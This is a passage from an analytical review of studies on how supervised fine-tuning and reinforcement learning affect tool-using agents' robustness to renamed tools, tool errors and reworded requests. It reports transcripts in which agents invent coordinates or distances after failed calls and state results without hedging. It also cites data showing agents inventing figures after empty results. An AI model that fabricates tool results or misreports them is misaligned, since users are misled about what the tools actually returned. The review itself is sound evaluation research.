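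Accuracy is more useful for choosing between two finished agents. Retention is better for judging how much damage a change did, although it can make a weak agent look robust. The base model fails most tasks before anything changes, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Its retention even exceeded 100% when the call format changed.

Lv and colleagues also measure how agents behave before they answer. The tool error rate is the share of calls that are invalid. A valid call to the wrong tool does not necessarily count as an error, so in one test they count calls to a forbidden tool instead. Relative changes in the error rate can mislead when the starting rate is tiny. After the distance tool was given a random name, the SFT agent's error rate rose from 0.13% to 9.45%. That is about 74 times the original rate, but more than nine in ten calls were still valid.

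The active exploration score measures how soon an agent changes course after a tool fails. It equals $e^{-(n-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of invalid attempts with the old call. An agent scores 1 if it switches after one failure, 0.37 after two and 0.14 after three. Some of the SFT agent's average scores are 0.0000. The formula is unlikely to give a value that low in such short tasks, so an agent that never switches presumably scores 0. The other two measures are the average number of calls on solvable tasks and the refusal rate, which is the share of impossible tasks that the agent declares impossible.

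### Why the overall figures understate the damage

Many of the tests change a single tool, but the accuracy figures cover all 880 tasks, including those that never need it. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of an agent's originally correct answers depends on the changed tool, and that the agent retains a fraction $r$ of those. If the other answers stay the same, overall retention as a fraction is

$$R = 1 - f(1 - r).$$

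Questions about distance make up 28.4% of the tasks. An agent that fails all of them after a change but is otherwise unaffected still has an overall retention of 71.6%.

When the distance tool returned an error message, the SFT agent's retention was 71.4%. It gave 207 fewer correct answers, and at its average accuracy it would originally have solved about 206 of the distance tasks, so it probably failed almost all the tasks that needed the tool. The RL agent's overall retention was 79.6%, and the same calculation puts its retention on distance tasks at about 28%. The gap between the agents is therefore eight points across all tasks but nearly 30 on distance tasks. These estimates assume that each agent was originally as accurate on distance questions as on the rest, which may not be true, since distance questions often need several calls.

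Questions about ticket prices make up another 34.1% of the tasks, and the coordinate search is a step in many chains. Some tool changes therefore affect more tasks than others, so a lower overall score after one change does not by itself mean that agents find that tool harder to replace.

### The check with a live service

An agent might fail in a simulation for reasons that would not arise with real software. To test this, Lv and colleagues replaced the simulated distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese map provider. They put the service's real results into the training and test data and retrained both agents. They then repeated the tests with renamed tools, a new result format, errors, empty results, redirections and a fatal error.

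The results followed the same pattern as the simulation. The RL-trained model retained more accuracy than the SFT-trained model when tool names changed, and it adapted to redirections that the SFT-trained model ignored. Both models got worse when a tool returned nothing and rarely refused impossible tasks. The paper presents these results in graphs without a table of values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

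The check makes it unlikely that artificial distances or tidy simulated results caused the failures. It replaced only one of the twelve tools and kept the same model and kinds of question, so it is not an independent replication. It also does not show what happens when an agent trained only in a simulation first uses real software, because both agents trained with the live service.

### Limits, and which of them could favour RL

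The experiment tested one modest-sized model in one small domain with exact answers. A larger model might interpret changed tool descriptions better after either kind of training, and an agent with hundreds of tools might have more trouble finding the right replacement. Neither possibility clearly favours supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The learning rates are a more specific concern. The rate for SFT was 30 times the rate for RL. Different methods often need different rates, so the ratio alone does not make the comparison unfair, but Lv and colleagues report only one rate for each method, and the side effects of SFT can depend heavily on this choice. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained the same base model by SFT on a different collection of tool calls:

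| Training | New tool-use task | Average of six general benchmarks | Instruction following (one of the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.2% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| SFT, learning rate 0.00001, batch size 16 | 66.3% | 63.5% | 69.9% |
| SFT, learning rate 0.00005, batch size 64 | 67.4% | 54.3% | 40.1% |

The more aggressive setting gained one point on the new task and lost nine on the general benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen it. Instruction following fell steeply, which matters because an agent has to follow a changed tool description. But Joshi and colleagues did not change any tools, so the link to robustness is an inference.

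The learning rate that Lv and colleagues used lies between these two. It isn't necessarily harmful. When Joshi and colleagues used the same rate to train on science questions with a batch size of 16, average performance on nine earlier abilities fell by only 1.4 points. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found that low rates tend to preserve a model's existing features and abilities.

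The same issue weakens some of the earlier evidence that SFT forgets more than RL. Joshi and colleagues repeated the instruction-following experiment of Chen and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, SFT's performance drop on other tasks shrank from 25.9 points to 1.6, slightly less than GRPO's 2.0. But SFT also gained less on instruction following, 18.2 points instead of 22.6, while GRPO gained 21.4. In a smaller Llama model, SFT still forgot more than GRPO, even with the lower learning rate and smaller batch.

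A lower learning rate might not have made the SFT agent more robust, though. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems, without tools. After one pass through the data, the models showed limited improvement in other subjects, and a lower learning rate reduced it further. Over eight passes, performance on several other tasks first fell, then recovered and rose above the base model's, so stopping early would have understated how well SFT generalized.

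Training of the agent in the Beijing directory may also have stopped too early. Between steps 600 and 800 of SFT, its accuracy with the tools in reverse order rose from 15.1% to 39.7%, while its accuracy in the original setting rose by only 0.7 points. An agent's accuracy on familiar tasks can evidently level off while its accuracy in a changed environment is still shifting. The effect of another 800 steps is unknown.

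Only the RL agent met failed calls in training, which gave it another advantage. This is realistic, because a developer who chooses RL gets that experience automatically, but it means the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning from rewards from the effect of having seen failures. The advantage should matter most in the tests where tools return errors, and less where only a name changes.

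Lv and colleagues report one score for each agent on each test, without error bars or results from repeated training. With 880 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the selection of tasks alone. Rerunning an agent can also change its score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and finds that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting Lv and colleagues used, which makes a model choose its most probable token each time. Looking up a place takes fewer steps than repairing software, so scores may vary less, but training a second agent from scratch would introduce differences that rerunning the first does not reveal. Small gaps between SFT and RL therefore deserve little weight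 here too, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest ones, such as RL's lead of almost 29 points when the directory was changed to a medical one.

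## When tool names, descriptions or requests are reworded

Renaming a tool without changing what it does can show whether an agent relies on the tool's description or on the name it remembers from training. An agent that relies on the description can still use the tool, while one that relies on the remembered name will call the tool by a name that no longer exists.

Lv and colleagues call reliance on remembered names symbolic anchoring. To test for it in the Beijing directory, they altered the distance calculator, the coordinate search and the adult ticket price, three of the twelve tools, one at a time. They gave each tool a synonym (`search_map_coordinates` became `lookup_location_latlong`), then a slightly altered name (`search_for_map_coordinates`), then a meaningless one (`Tool_c3d8`). In a harder test, the tool kept its name, but its new description ruled out the old use, and another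 tool did that job instead. In separate tests, they changed the rule for ticket prices and the wording of users' requests.

| Change | What changed | Base model | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Distance | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| | Coordinates | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| | Adult price | 102% | 95% | 96% |
| Slightly altered name | Distance | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| | Coordinates | 103% | 99% | 98% |
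| | Adult price | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Meaningless name | Distance | 77% | 73% | 96% |
| | Coordinates | 79% | 83% | 100% |
| | Adult price | 74% | 81% | 87% |
| Familiar name, old use forbidden | Distance | 78% | 63% | 75% |
| | Coordinates | 65% | 69% | 80% |
| | Adult price | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| New price rule | Adult price | 95% | 84% | 101% |
| | Child price | 104% | 93% | 101% |
| Rephrased request | All requests | 71% | 95% | 82% |
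| Padded request | All requests | 48% | 91% | 67% |

All the figures are retention. (The paper labels the column for rephrased requests as a ratio of call counts, but dividing the accuracies confirms that it is retention.)

### New names for the same tools

Synonyms did little damage to either trained agent, but with meaningless names the SFT agent kept 73 to 83% of its accuracy, while the RL agent kept 87 to 100%.

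Here too, the overall score hides some of the damage because it includes tasks that never use the renamed tool. After the distance calculator became `Tool_a2fb`, the SFT agent gave 194 fewer correct answers. It had solved an estimated 206 of the roughly 250 distance tasks before the change, so it seems to have lost nearly all of those answers. The RL agent lost 31 of an estimated 228. The SFT agent also made about 240 invalid calls, roughly one per distance task, which is consistent with trying the old name once, getting an error and answering anyway.

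A small change to a tool's name can do as much harm as a large one. When `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the SFT agent kept only 81% of its accuracy, the same as with a meaningless name. It kept 95% when the tool became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`. Its rate of invalid calls was 17.3% with the "1" and 4.8% with the synonyms. A likely reason is that the model writes names token by token, and SFT has made `get_adult` a very probable sequence. Once the model has written `get_`, it tends to continue with `adult`, which a name with a different start avoids. The other two slight changes inserted "the" and "for", which read more naturally, and each lowered accuracy by less than one point.

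In one transcript, the SFT agent calls `search_map_coordinates` after the tool has been renamed `search_for_map_coordinates`, and is told that no such tool is registered. It then makes up coordinates for the place it could not look up and passes them to the distance calculator.

With meaningless tool names, the base model kept 74 to 79% of its accuracy, about as much as the SFT agent. Tool names are useful information, and even a model with no training on these tools relies on them. On this evidence, SFT left the dependence on names roughly as it was, and RL removed most of it. However, the base model solved only 29% of tasks before the names were changed, so the share of accuracy it kept is only a rough guide.

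### A familiar name with a new meaning

Performance fell most when a tool changed but kept its familiar name. In one version of this test, the distance calculator is described as returning only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for checking the connection. In a published transcript, an agent writes that it will use this fixed distance, calls the tool and reports 300 metres as the distance between two other places. The agent had evidently read the description, so at least some failures in this test come from using a tool in a way that contradicts its description.

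The SFT agent called the forbidden tool far more often than the RL agent did, at a rate of 22.0% against 6.4% for distance and 23.4% against 4.8% for adult prices. But with the coordinate search, the RL agent lost a fifth of its accuracy even though it called the forbidden tool at a rate of only 0.1%. It also made fewer calls than usual, 2.45 per task instead of 2.68, so it may have skipped the lookup without using the replacement tool.

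The new descriptions seem to have also caused errors on tasks that did not need the affected tool. The SFT agent lost 270 correct answers when the trap was in the distance calculator, although only about 250 tasks concern distances. It lost 365 when the trap was in the adult price tool, although only about 300 tasks concern prices of any kind. This inference would not hold if the test set has more of these questions than the full dataset.

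The change in the price rule tests whether an agent applies a new fact about a tool whose name and format stay the same. The price tools return a discounted price, so an agent that needs the original price has to undo the discount. In training, an adult paid 0.5 times the original price and a child paid 0.2 times. Each test changed one of these factors to 0.1. The RL agent lost no accuracy, while the SFT agent kept 84% of its accuracy when the adult factor changed and 93% when the child factor changed.

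In one of the SFT agent's failures, the tool returns a discounted price of 18.8. The agent writes that the factor is now 0.1 and that 18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0, then answers "94.0 (188)". The correct price is 188. The 94.0 fits the old child factor of 0.2. Lv and colleagues attribute the error to the old adult factor of 0.5, but that would give 37.6. Either way, the agent stated the new rule correctly and then wrote a result that fits an old one.

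### Reworded requests favour the SFT agent

The result reverses when the request changes instead of the tool. Lv and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test questions in two ways. Rephrasing turned an instruction to calculate a distance into "Spatially, what's the meter gap" between two places. Padding surrounded a simple phone-number lookup with more than a hundred words of greetings, thanks and remarks about old notes.

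When requests were padded, the RL agent kept 67% of its accuracy and the SFT agent kept 91%. When requests were rephrased, the figures were 82% and 95%. The SFT agent also gave more correct answers than the RL agent. Padding cut the RL agent's correct answers from 804 to 537 and the SFT agent's from 724 to 662, so the SFT agent went from nine percentage points behind to 14 ahead.

This result deserves as much weight as the results on names, because a renamed tool affects only the tasks that need it, while a talkative user can affect any task. Of these two agents, the SFT agent would be the better choice for a developer with stable tools and talkative customers. The result also limits the claim that RL teaches an agent to attend to meaning, since the RL agent paid closer attention to the meaning of tool descriptions but was worse at finding the meaning of a wordy request.

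Lv and colleagues mention the RL agent's drop in a figure caption but do not explain it. Both agents trained on the same plainly worded requests, so neither had seen padded ones in training. The RL agent may have kept a weakness of its base model, which retained only 48% of its accuracy when requests were padded. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL tends to leave a model closer to its base. But nobody measured how far the two agents had moved from the base model, and each method had only one training run, so another RL agent might have turned out differently.

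### Does robustness fall as training goes on?

Lv and colleagues report that agents consistently become less robust to renaming the longer they train, and that the decline is especially sharp for SFT. Their detailed results only partly support this. The table gives retention at several points in training for the two changes they single out.

| Change | Tool | SFT, step 200 | SFT, step 400 | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 40 | RL, step 160 | RL, step 280 |
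|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless name | Distance | 68% | 71% | 73% | 101% | 93% | 96% |
| | Coordinates | 64% | 71% | 83% | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| | Adult price | 90% | 74% | 81% | 98% | 89% | 87% |
| Old use forbidden | Distance | 78% | 61% | 63% | 92% | 76% | 75% |
| | Coordinates | 49% | 68% | 69% | 93% | 88% | 80% |
| | Adult price | 32% | 46% | 50% | 82% | 78% | 70% |

The SFT agent's retention rose between steps 200 and 800 in four of the six rows, and between steps 400 and 800 in all six. By contrast, the RL agent's retention declined steadily in the test with forbidden uses, falling for every tool.

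With the distance calculator, the agent's accuracy after the change rose from 49.9% at step 40 to 68.2% at step 280. Retention still fell because accuracy in the original setting rose faster. A developer who expected the tool's description to change would therefore still choose the final version.

The claim about invalid calls has a similar problem. With meaningless names, the SFT agent's rate of invalid calls fell between steps 200 and 800 for all three tools, from 10–14% to 6–9%, although Lv and colleagues describe a sharp increase. For two of the tools, the rate did rise relative to the agent's error rate with the original names, because that rate had become tiny.

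The price rule supports the claim better. With the adult factor changed, the SFT agent's accuracy fell from 72.8% at step 200 to 68.9% at step 800, while its accuracy in the original setting rose from 65.6% to 82.3%. We would expect this pattern if the old rule were becoming harder to override.

Step 200 is an odd starting point, though, because the agent did better after the price rule changed than before, and its retention on padded requests was 129%. It averaged 2.2 calls per task in the original setting and 3.0 with padding, so it may have been stopping too early on ordinary requests. Any trend measured from step 200 partly reflects this behavior.

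### Renaming commands in 16 environments

A result from one model in one directory cannot show how common reliance on names is. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 16 environments from two public collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. These include household tasks, online shopping, science experiments, databases and word games.

PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) puts a layer of software between the agent and the environment. The layer replaces the command names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's commands back before the environment receives them, so the tasks and the effects of each command stay the same. One version uses synonyms that several reviewers checked for equivalent meaning, such as `press` for `click`. The other uses symbols such as `z1` and `z2`. If the agent uses an old name, it gets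 an error.

The sharpest drop was on the AgentBench version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model trained by SFT on AgentBench trajectories, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. The paper elsewhere lists this model as having 13 billion parameters. A related 70-billion-parameter model fell from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols, so greater size did not prevent the drop.

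This comparison cannot isolate the effect of SFT because it includes no Llama 2 model without SFT. The agents that did not receive this training are commercial OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini lost at most ten points in WebShop, but GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols.

The AgentGym results are more informative because Gu and colleagues tested the same models before and after SFT:

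| Environment and model | Before SFT: original names | Synonyms | Symbols | After SFT: original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3 4B | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| SciWorld (science experiments), Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| SciWorld, Gemma 3 4B | 48.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
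| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| WebShop, Gemma 3 4B | 28.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 | 85.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
| SQLGym (database queries), Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| TextCraft (crafting game), Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 |

In ALFWorld, SFT raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points with the original names, but when the names changed, the trained model scored 10.5 to 14.5 points below the untrained one. In SciWorld, the trained models lost much of their gain but still scored higher than their untrained versions. In WebShop, Qwen3-8B kept almost all of a very large gain, so SFT had clearly taught it more than names.

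In a WebShop transcript, a trained agent uses `click` after the command has been renamed `press`. The environment replies that `click` is invalid and that the agent should use `press`, but the agent's next action is another `click`. In an ALFWorld transcript, an agent keeps writing "go to" after the environment has told it to write "navigate to".

Gu and colleagues counted these old commands. In SciWorld with synonyms, Gemma 3 4B used an average of 0.15 per task before SFT and 13.2 after. Qwen3-14B went from 0.03 to 3.9. Untrained models almost never used old commands, with one exception. When SQLGym's label for a block of database code was changed from the usual `sql` to `query`, the untrained Gemma 3 4B used the old label 6.9 times per task. It had presumably learned that convention from ordinary code, so a model can rely on familiar names without any agent training.

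### Where renaming did little harm

In SQLGym and TextCraft, trained models lost about as little performance as untrained ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because both environments have few commands. SQLGym has one command and 3,000 training trajectories, and TextCraft has three commands and 374 trajectories. SciWorld has 26 commands and 2,120 trajectories, so an agent sees each command less often and may resort to memorising its name. They recommend breaking complex trajectories into simpler ones that each focus on one tool.

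The explanation is plausible but does not fit every case. The Weather environment has 19 commands and only 311 trajectories, about 16 per command compared with 82 in SciWorld. By this reasoning it should have been the worst affected, yet trained agents almost never used old commands there. However, Weather has only 20 test tasks, so its scores are weak evidence. The AgentBench version of WebShop has just two commands, but the performance of its trained agents collapsed. It had 351 training trajectories, while the AgentGym version, where models held up much better, had 3,930. The number of examples may therefore matter more than the number of commands, although the two versions also tested different models.

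SFT cut Qwen3-14B's score from 100 to 32 on both a maze game and the word game Wordle before any names were changed. Small drops after renaming in these environments are poor evidence of robustness because the scores were already low.

The symbol version can also make the instructions hard to read. In TextCraft, the software replaced words throughout the prompt, so the agent read that it could "z1 an object" and look up "the game z2". A lower score may reflect confusing instructions as well as reliance on old names. Untrained models' scores help separate these causes. Most of these models coped with the symbols, but Gemma 3 4B fell from 42 to 24 before any SFT.

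Gu and colleagues softened their conclusion between versions of their paper, and the results fit the softer wording better. In the preprint, they wrote that SFT on trajectories "substantially amplifies" reliance on the interface. In the ICML version, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, they write that it "can amplify" this reliance and that agents degrade sharply "in several environments".

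### Interface Reliance

A drop in score shows that a new name caused trouble but not whether the agent preferred the old one. To measure that preference, Gu and colleagues offered each command under its original name and a synonym at the same time. Both worked. For task $k$, let $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ be the number of calls under the original name and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ the number under the synonym. Over $K$ tasks, Interface Reliance is

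$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right).$$

The constant $\alpha$, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means that the agent has no overall preference, and a ratio above 1 means that it favours the original names. The researchers ran every test twice, listing a different set of names first each time, and averaged the results.

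If an agent makes one call under the synonym in one task and 20 calls under the original name in another, the two ratios are (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which comes almost entirely from the second task. Interface Reliance is their geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 21, or about 3.2. The difference matters because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so one long task can contain many calls that reflect a single choice.

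In SciWorld, SFT raised Gemma 3 4B's Interface Reliance from 0.88 to 7.69 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.53 to 2.65. In ALFWorld, Gemma's rose from 0.99 to 4.37 and Qwen's from 1.00 to 1.42. In Wordle, both models' scores stayed close to 1. Since both names worked equally well, the increases are direct evidence that SFT can teach a preference for the names themselves.

The highest value, 15.5, is for AgentLM-13B in the AgentBench version of ALFWorld, where the renamed items were the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that introduce the parts of each reply. It therefore measures reliance on a reply format, not on tool names. It also depends heavily on $\alpha$, rising to 29.8 with $\alpha$ = 0.5 and falling to 8.3 with $\alpha$ = 2.

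An Interface Reliance near 1 can also be misleading. Gu and colleagues interpret it as a weak preference, but a task with no calls under either name also contributes a ratio of exactly 1, whatever the value of $\alpha$. AgentLM-13B's Interface Reliance in WebShop was 1.00 at all three settings of $\alpha$, although its score there collapsed when the names changed. It may have made very few calls that the measure could count.

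### Reliance can rise and then fall

Gu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of AgentBench trajectories and tested it after each pass. On database tasks, scores with the original names rose early in training, while scores with new names fell and Interface Reliance increased. With further training, scores with new names recovered and the gap narrowed. A developer who stopped training at the first good score with the original names could have picked one of the most brittle versions.

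The recovery was weaker in an environment where the agent operates a computer by typing commands, and it appeared mainly with symbols. There was no real recovery in SciWorld, where both Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B still did much worse with new names after eight passes.

These curves, like the Beijing directory results, show that longer SFT does not steadily make an agent more dependent on names. The models in the AgentGym comparison trained for only one pass. Judging by these curves, they may have been tested near their most brittle stage in some environments, though the SciWorld curves suggest that more training would not have helped everywhere.

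### Renaming tests on agents trained by RL

Gu and colleagues compared SFT with no SFT, so PIPE cannot show whether RL avoids the problem. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 models on 199 tasks that each call for a single request to a tool, under 22 kinds of disturbance. Five of the models are versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The table compares the base model with two versions that trained on undisturbed examples, one by SFT and one by GRPO. (The other two trained by GRPO on examples that included disturbances.)

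| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost to typos and rewording | Points lost to misleading names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8% | 1.4 | 44.6 |
| SFT | 59.8% | 1.9 | 44.3 |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 2.0 | 45.0 |

In the tests with misleading names, the agent must choose between similar tools using the cost or response time in their descriptions. The wrong tool may have a name ending in `_Fast` or `_Budget` even though its description gives a worse figure. Other variants use neutral endings or abbreviate the correct tool's name. The most common mistake was choosing the tool whose name sounded efficient. RL on unaltered examples gave no visible advantage, which is evidence against the idea that rewards alone make an agent read descriptions.

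Larger models' scores also fell. LoopTool, another family trained by RL, lost 42.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 50.9 at 32 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 32.6 points.

The AgentRobustBench results only partly conflict with those from the Beijing directory. There, the RL agent had learned a fixed set of tools and received errors when it called a name that did not exist. In AgentRobustBench, the misleading tool is a valid choice, so the agent gets no error. The margins of error are also about seven points, which could hide a modest difference between the methods. The small losses from rewording don't settle whether RL agents handle unusual requests badly, because that column averages typos, rephrased requests and reworded descriptions, and none of the tests added long irrelevant passages.

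What the agent sees during training also matters. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) varied the information given with the tools in ALFWorld. The sparsest version gave a one-line description of each tool. A fuller version added a list of currently valid tools after every step, and the fullest also explained when to use each tool and what the agent was carrying. They describe two RL methods, GRPO and a variant that also assigns credit to individual steps.

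They then changed the tools in two ways. The milder change renamed the tools and their parameters, so `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. The stronger change also merged 13 tools into five, so the same move became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Agents trained with sparse information did well in the original setting, but their performance fell sharply after the stronger change. Agents trained with fuller information adapted much better. Adding that information only after training worked less well than including it during training.

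Part of this advantage comes at run time from the list of valid tools, which gives the agent the current names at every step. The simulator supplies that list, and many real services have no equivalent. Still, agents with similar scores in the original setting differed greatly after the change, so RL training alone is not enough to make an agent robust to a new interface.

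## When tools fail, redirect the agent or must be used in a new order

Reading a tool's description helps an agent choose its first call, but the agent must then act on what the tool returns, which may be an error, an empty result or an instruction to do something else. Lv and colleagues tested this in the Beijing directory by changing what a tool returned. In separate tests, they changed the order in which an agent had to use the tools.

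### Errors, empty results and instructions

The mildest test changed the layout of a result from `{"location": "116.35,40.22"}` to `{location is 116.35,40.22}`. In three harder tests, one tool stopped working and a spare tool with a different name could do its job. The broken tool returned a plain error ("This tool is unavailable now"), an empty result, or an error that named the spare tool. In another test, the tool still worked, but only with a new value for one parameter, which the error message supplied. In a control test, the spare tool was apparently available but nothing failed.

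| What the tool returned | Tool | Base model | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result in a new layout | All | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Normal result (control) | Distance | 77% | 99% | 97% |
| | Coordinates | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| | Adult price | 85% | 100% | 97% |
| Plain error | Distance | 71% | 71% | 80% |
| | Coordinates | 86% | 75% | 83% |
| | Adult price | 71% | 56% | 59% |
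| Nothing | Distance | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| | Coordinates | 71% | 76% | 75% |
| | Adult price | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Error naming the spare tool | Distance | 80% | 71% | 97% |
| | Coordinates | 78% | 79% | 99% |
| | Adult price | 79% | 59% | 97% |
| Error giving a new parameter value | Distance | 104% | 71% | 75% |
| | Coordinates | 99% | 71% | 100% |
| | Adult price | 98% | 68% | 100% |

The SFT agent did about equally badly whether the broken tool returned a plain error, nothing, or the name of a working replacement. Compared with a plain error, naming the replacement raised retention by at most four points for the SFT agent and by 15 to 37 points for the RL agent. With the replacement named, the RL agent gave at most one fewer correct answer out of 880 than in the control.

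The base model scored only 78 to 80% in that test, but most of the loss also appeared in the control. Adding a spare tool to the list seems to have lowered its score more than the broken tool did.

One of the RL agent's results is an exception to the general pattern. When the distance calculator required a new parameter value, the agent corrected the value at once but kept only 75% of its accuracy, compared with 96% at step 160 of training. Its absolute accuracy on this test also fell, from 78.5% to 68.5%, so more training made it worse. Lv and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the result shows that an agent can correct a call after an error message and still fail the task.

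### Empty results

RL's advantage almost disappeared when a tool returned an empty result, which contains no instruction and no sign that anything is wrong. When the coordinate search returned nothing, the RL agent used the spare tool slightly more often, for 6.2% of its calls compared with 4.9% in the control. The SFT agent used it for 2.5% of its calls, compared with 2.6% in the control, so the empty result made no visible difference to its choice of tool.

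Lv and colleagues report a clear trend of agents adapting less well to such signals the longer they train. In their figures, retention fell only for the distance calculator, from 89% at step 200 to 70% at step 800 for the SFT agent and from 91% at step 40 to 76% at step 280 for the RL agent. Retention rose over the same periods for the other two tools.

Agents have the same trouble with real services. In tests of public web services, *SilentProbe* (2026) recorded 192 complete runs, of which 94 ended with an empty result. The agent tried a different search value in only 11 of those 94, and none of the 11 found anything. For example, after "information security" returned nothing, agents tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec". The service used a fixed vocabulary that the agents had never seen, so guessing synonyms was unlikely to work. Most of the answers were cautious, but 28% wrongly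 reported without any hedge that there was nothing to find, and 12% contained an invented figure.

The Beijing test was easier in one respect, because a working replacement was always available. An agent that treats every empty result as a fault would also waste calls, since sometimes there is nothing to find.

### What the agents did after an error

The transcripts from the test with a changed parameter show the difference most clearly. Both agents call the distance calculator with two pairs of coordinates and `mode` set to 2, and receive the error "The mode is updated now! Requires mode=3." The RL agent then repeats the call with the same coordinates but `mode` set to 3.

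The SFT agent writes that the mode is now 3, which it says makes Point B the main point and Point A a sub-point. Nothing in the error supports that interpretation. It then looks up the name for a phone number, although it already has both pairs of coordinates and only needs to correct the mode. The agent did take in the error, since it repeats the new value, but it failed to turn that value into a corrected call. Lv and colleagues instead label this transcript as ignoring the observation.

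The SFT agent more clearly carries on as if a call had worked in a test that offers no way around the error. It reads that the distance calculator is not available, then reports a calculated distance of 10,343.2 metres.

The SFT agent can sometimes recover when an error redirects it to another tool. In the published example, it needs the district of a place, calls the coordinate search by mistake and gets an error that names a different tool. It switches to that tool and gives the right district. The RL agent answers the same question by calling the district tool directly, so it never gets the error. Some of RL's advantage may therefore come from choosing better tools from the start.

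### Measuring how quickly an agent changes course

The active exploration score is 1 if an agent switches after one failed call and 0.37 if it switches after two. It provides more general evidence than a few transcripts.

| What the tool returned | Tool | Base model | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Distance | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
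| | Adult price | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Error naming the spare tool | Distance | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| | Coordinates | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| | Adult price | 0.72 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Error giving a new parameter value | Distance | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Coordinates | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| | Adult price | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Under the printed formula, an agent would need about eleven failed attempts in every task to score 0.0000, but the SFT agent averaged only 2.9 calls. A task therefore presumably scores 0 if the agent never switches.

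The other scores fit this reading. After plain errors from the distance calculator, the finished RL agent scored 0.4375, which is exactly 140/320. At step 80 it had scored 0.4699, which is (150 + 0.37)/320, as if it had switched after one failure in 150 tasks, after two in one task, and never in the other 169. On this reading, the score is close to the share of affected tasks in which the agent switched immediately. The finished SFT agent did so in only 2 of 320. (That is more tasks than the 250 or so expected from the full dataset's share of distance questions, so estimates of losses based on that share are rough.)

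The score also counts any repeated call as a failure to adapt, even though repeating a call is the right response to many real errors, such as a brief network timeout.

### Did RL teach this skill, or did SFT erase it?

Before any training on these tools, the base model scored between 0.65 and 1.00 when an error contained an instruction. By step 200 of SFT, no score on these tests was above 0.19. Most of the gap between the two agents therefore comes from SFT erasing an ability that RL preserved. RL also raised the two lowest scores, from 0.72 to 1.00 and from 0.65 to 0.86. It made the ability more useful too, since the base model often followed the instruction but still failed the task.

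SFT had a similar effect in the navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues, and the result also fits the argument that RL tends to leave a model close to its base.

RL did less well when tools returned plain errors. For two of the three tools, the RL agent changed course less readily than the base model did. Its score for the adult price tool was 0.35 at step 40 and 0.15 at step 280, compared with 0.58 for the base model. This may be because every tool worked during RL training, so a failed call usually meant that the agent had made a mistake. The agent would then earn a reward for correcting the call, but not for searching for another tool. RL seems to have preserved the agent's habit of following instructions better than its habit of looking for alternatives.

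### The open-loop hypothesis

Lv and colleagues' explanation is that SFT on clean recordings produces open-loop behaviour, while the penalty for ignoring errors pushes an RL agent towards closed-loop behaviour. (A thermostat is a closed-loop system, because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heating.)

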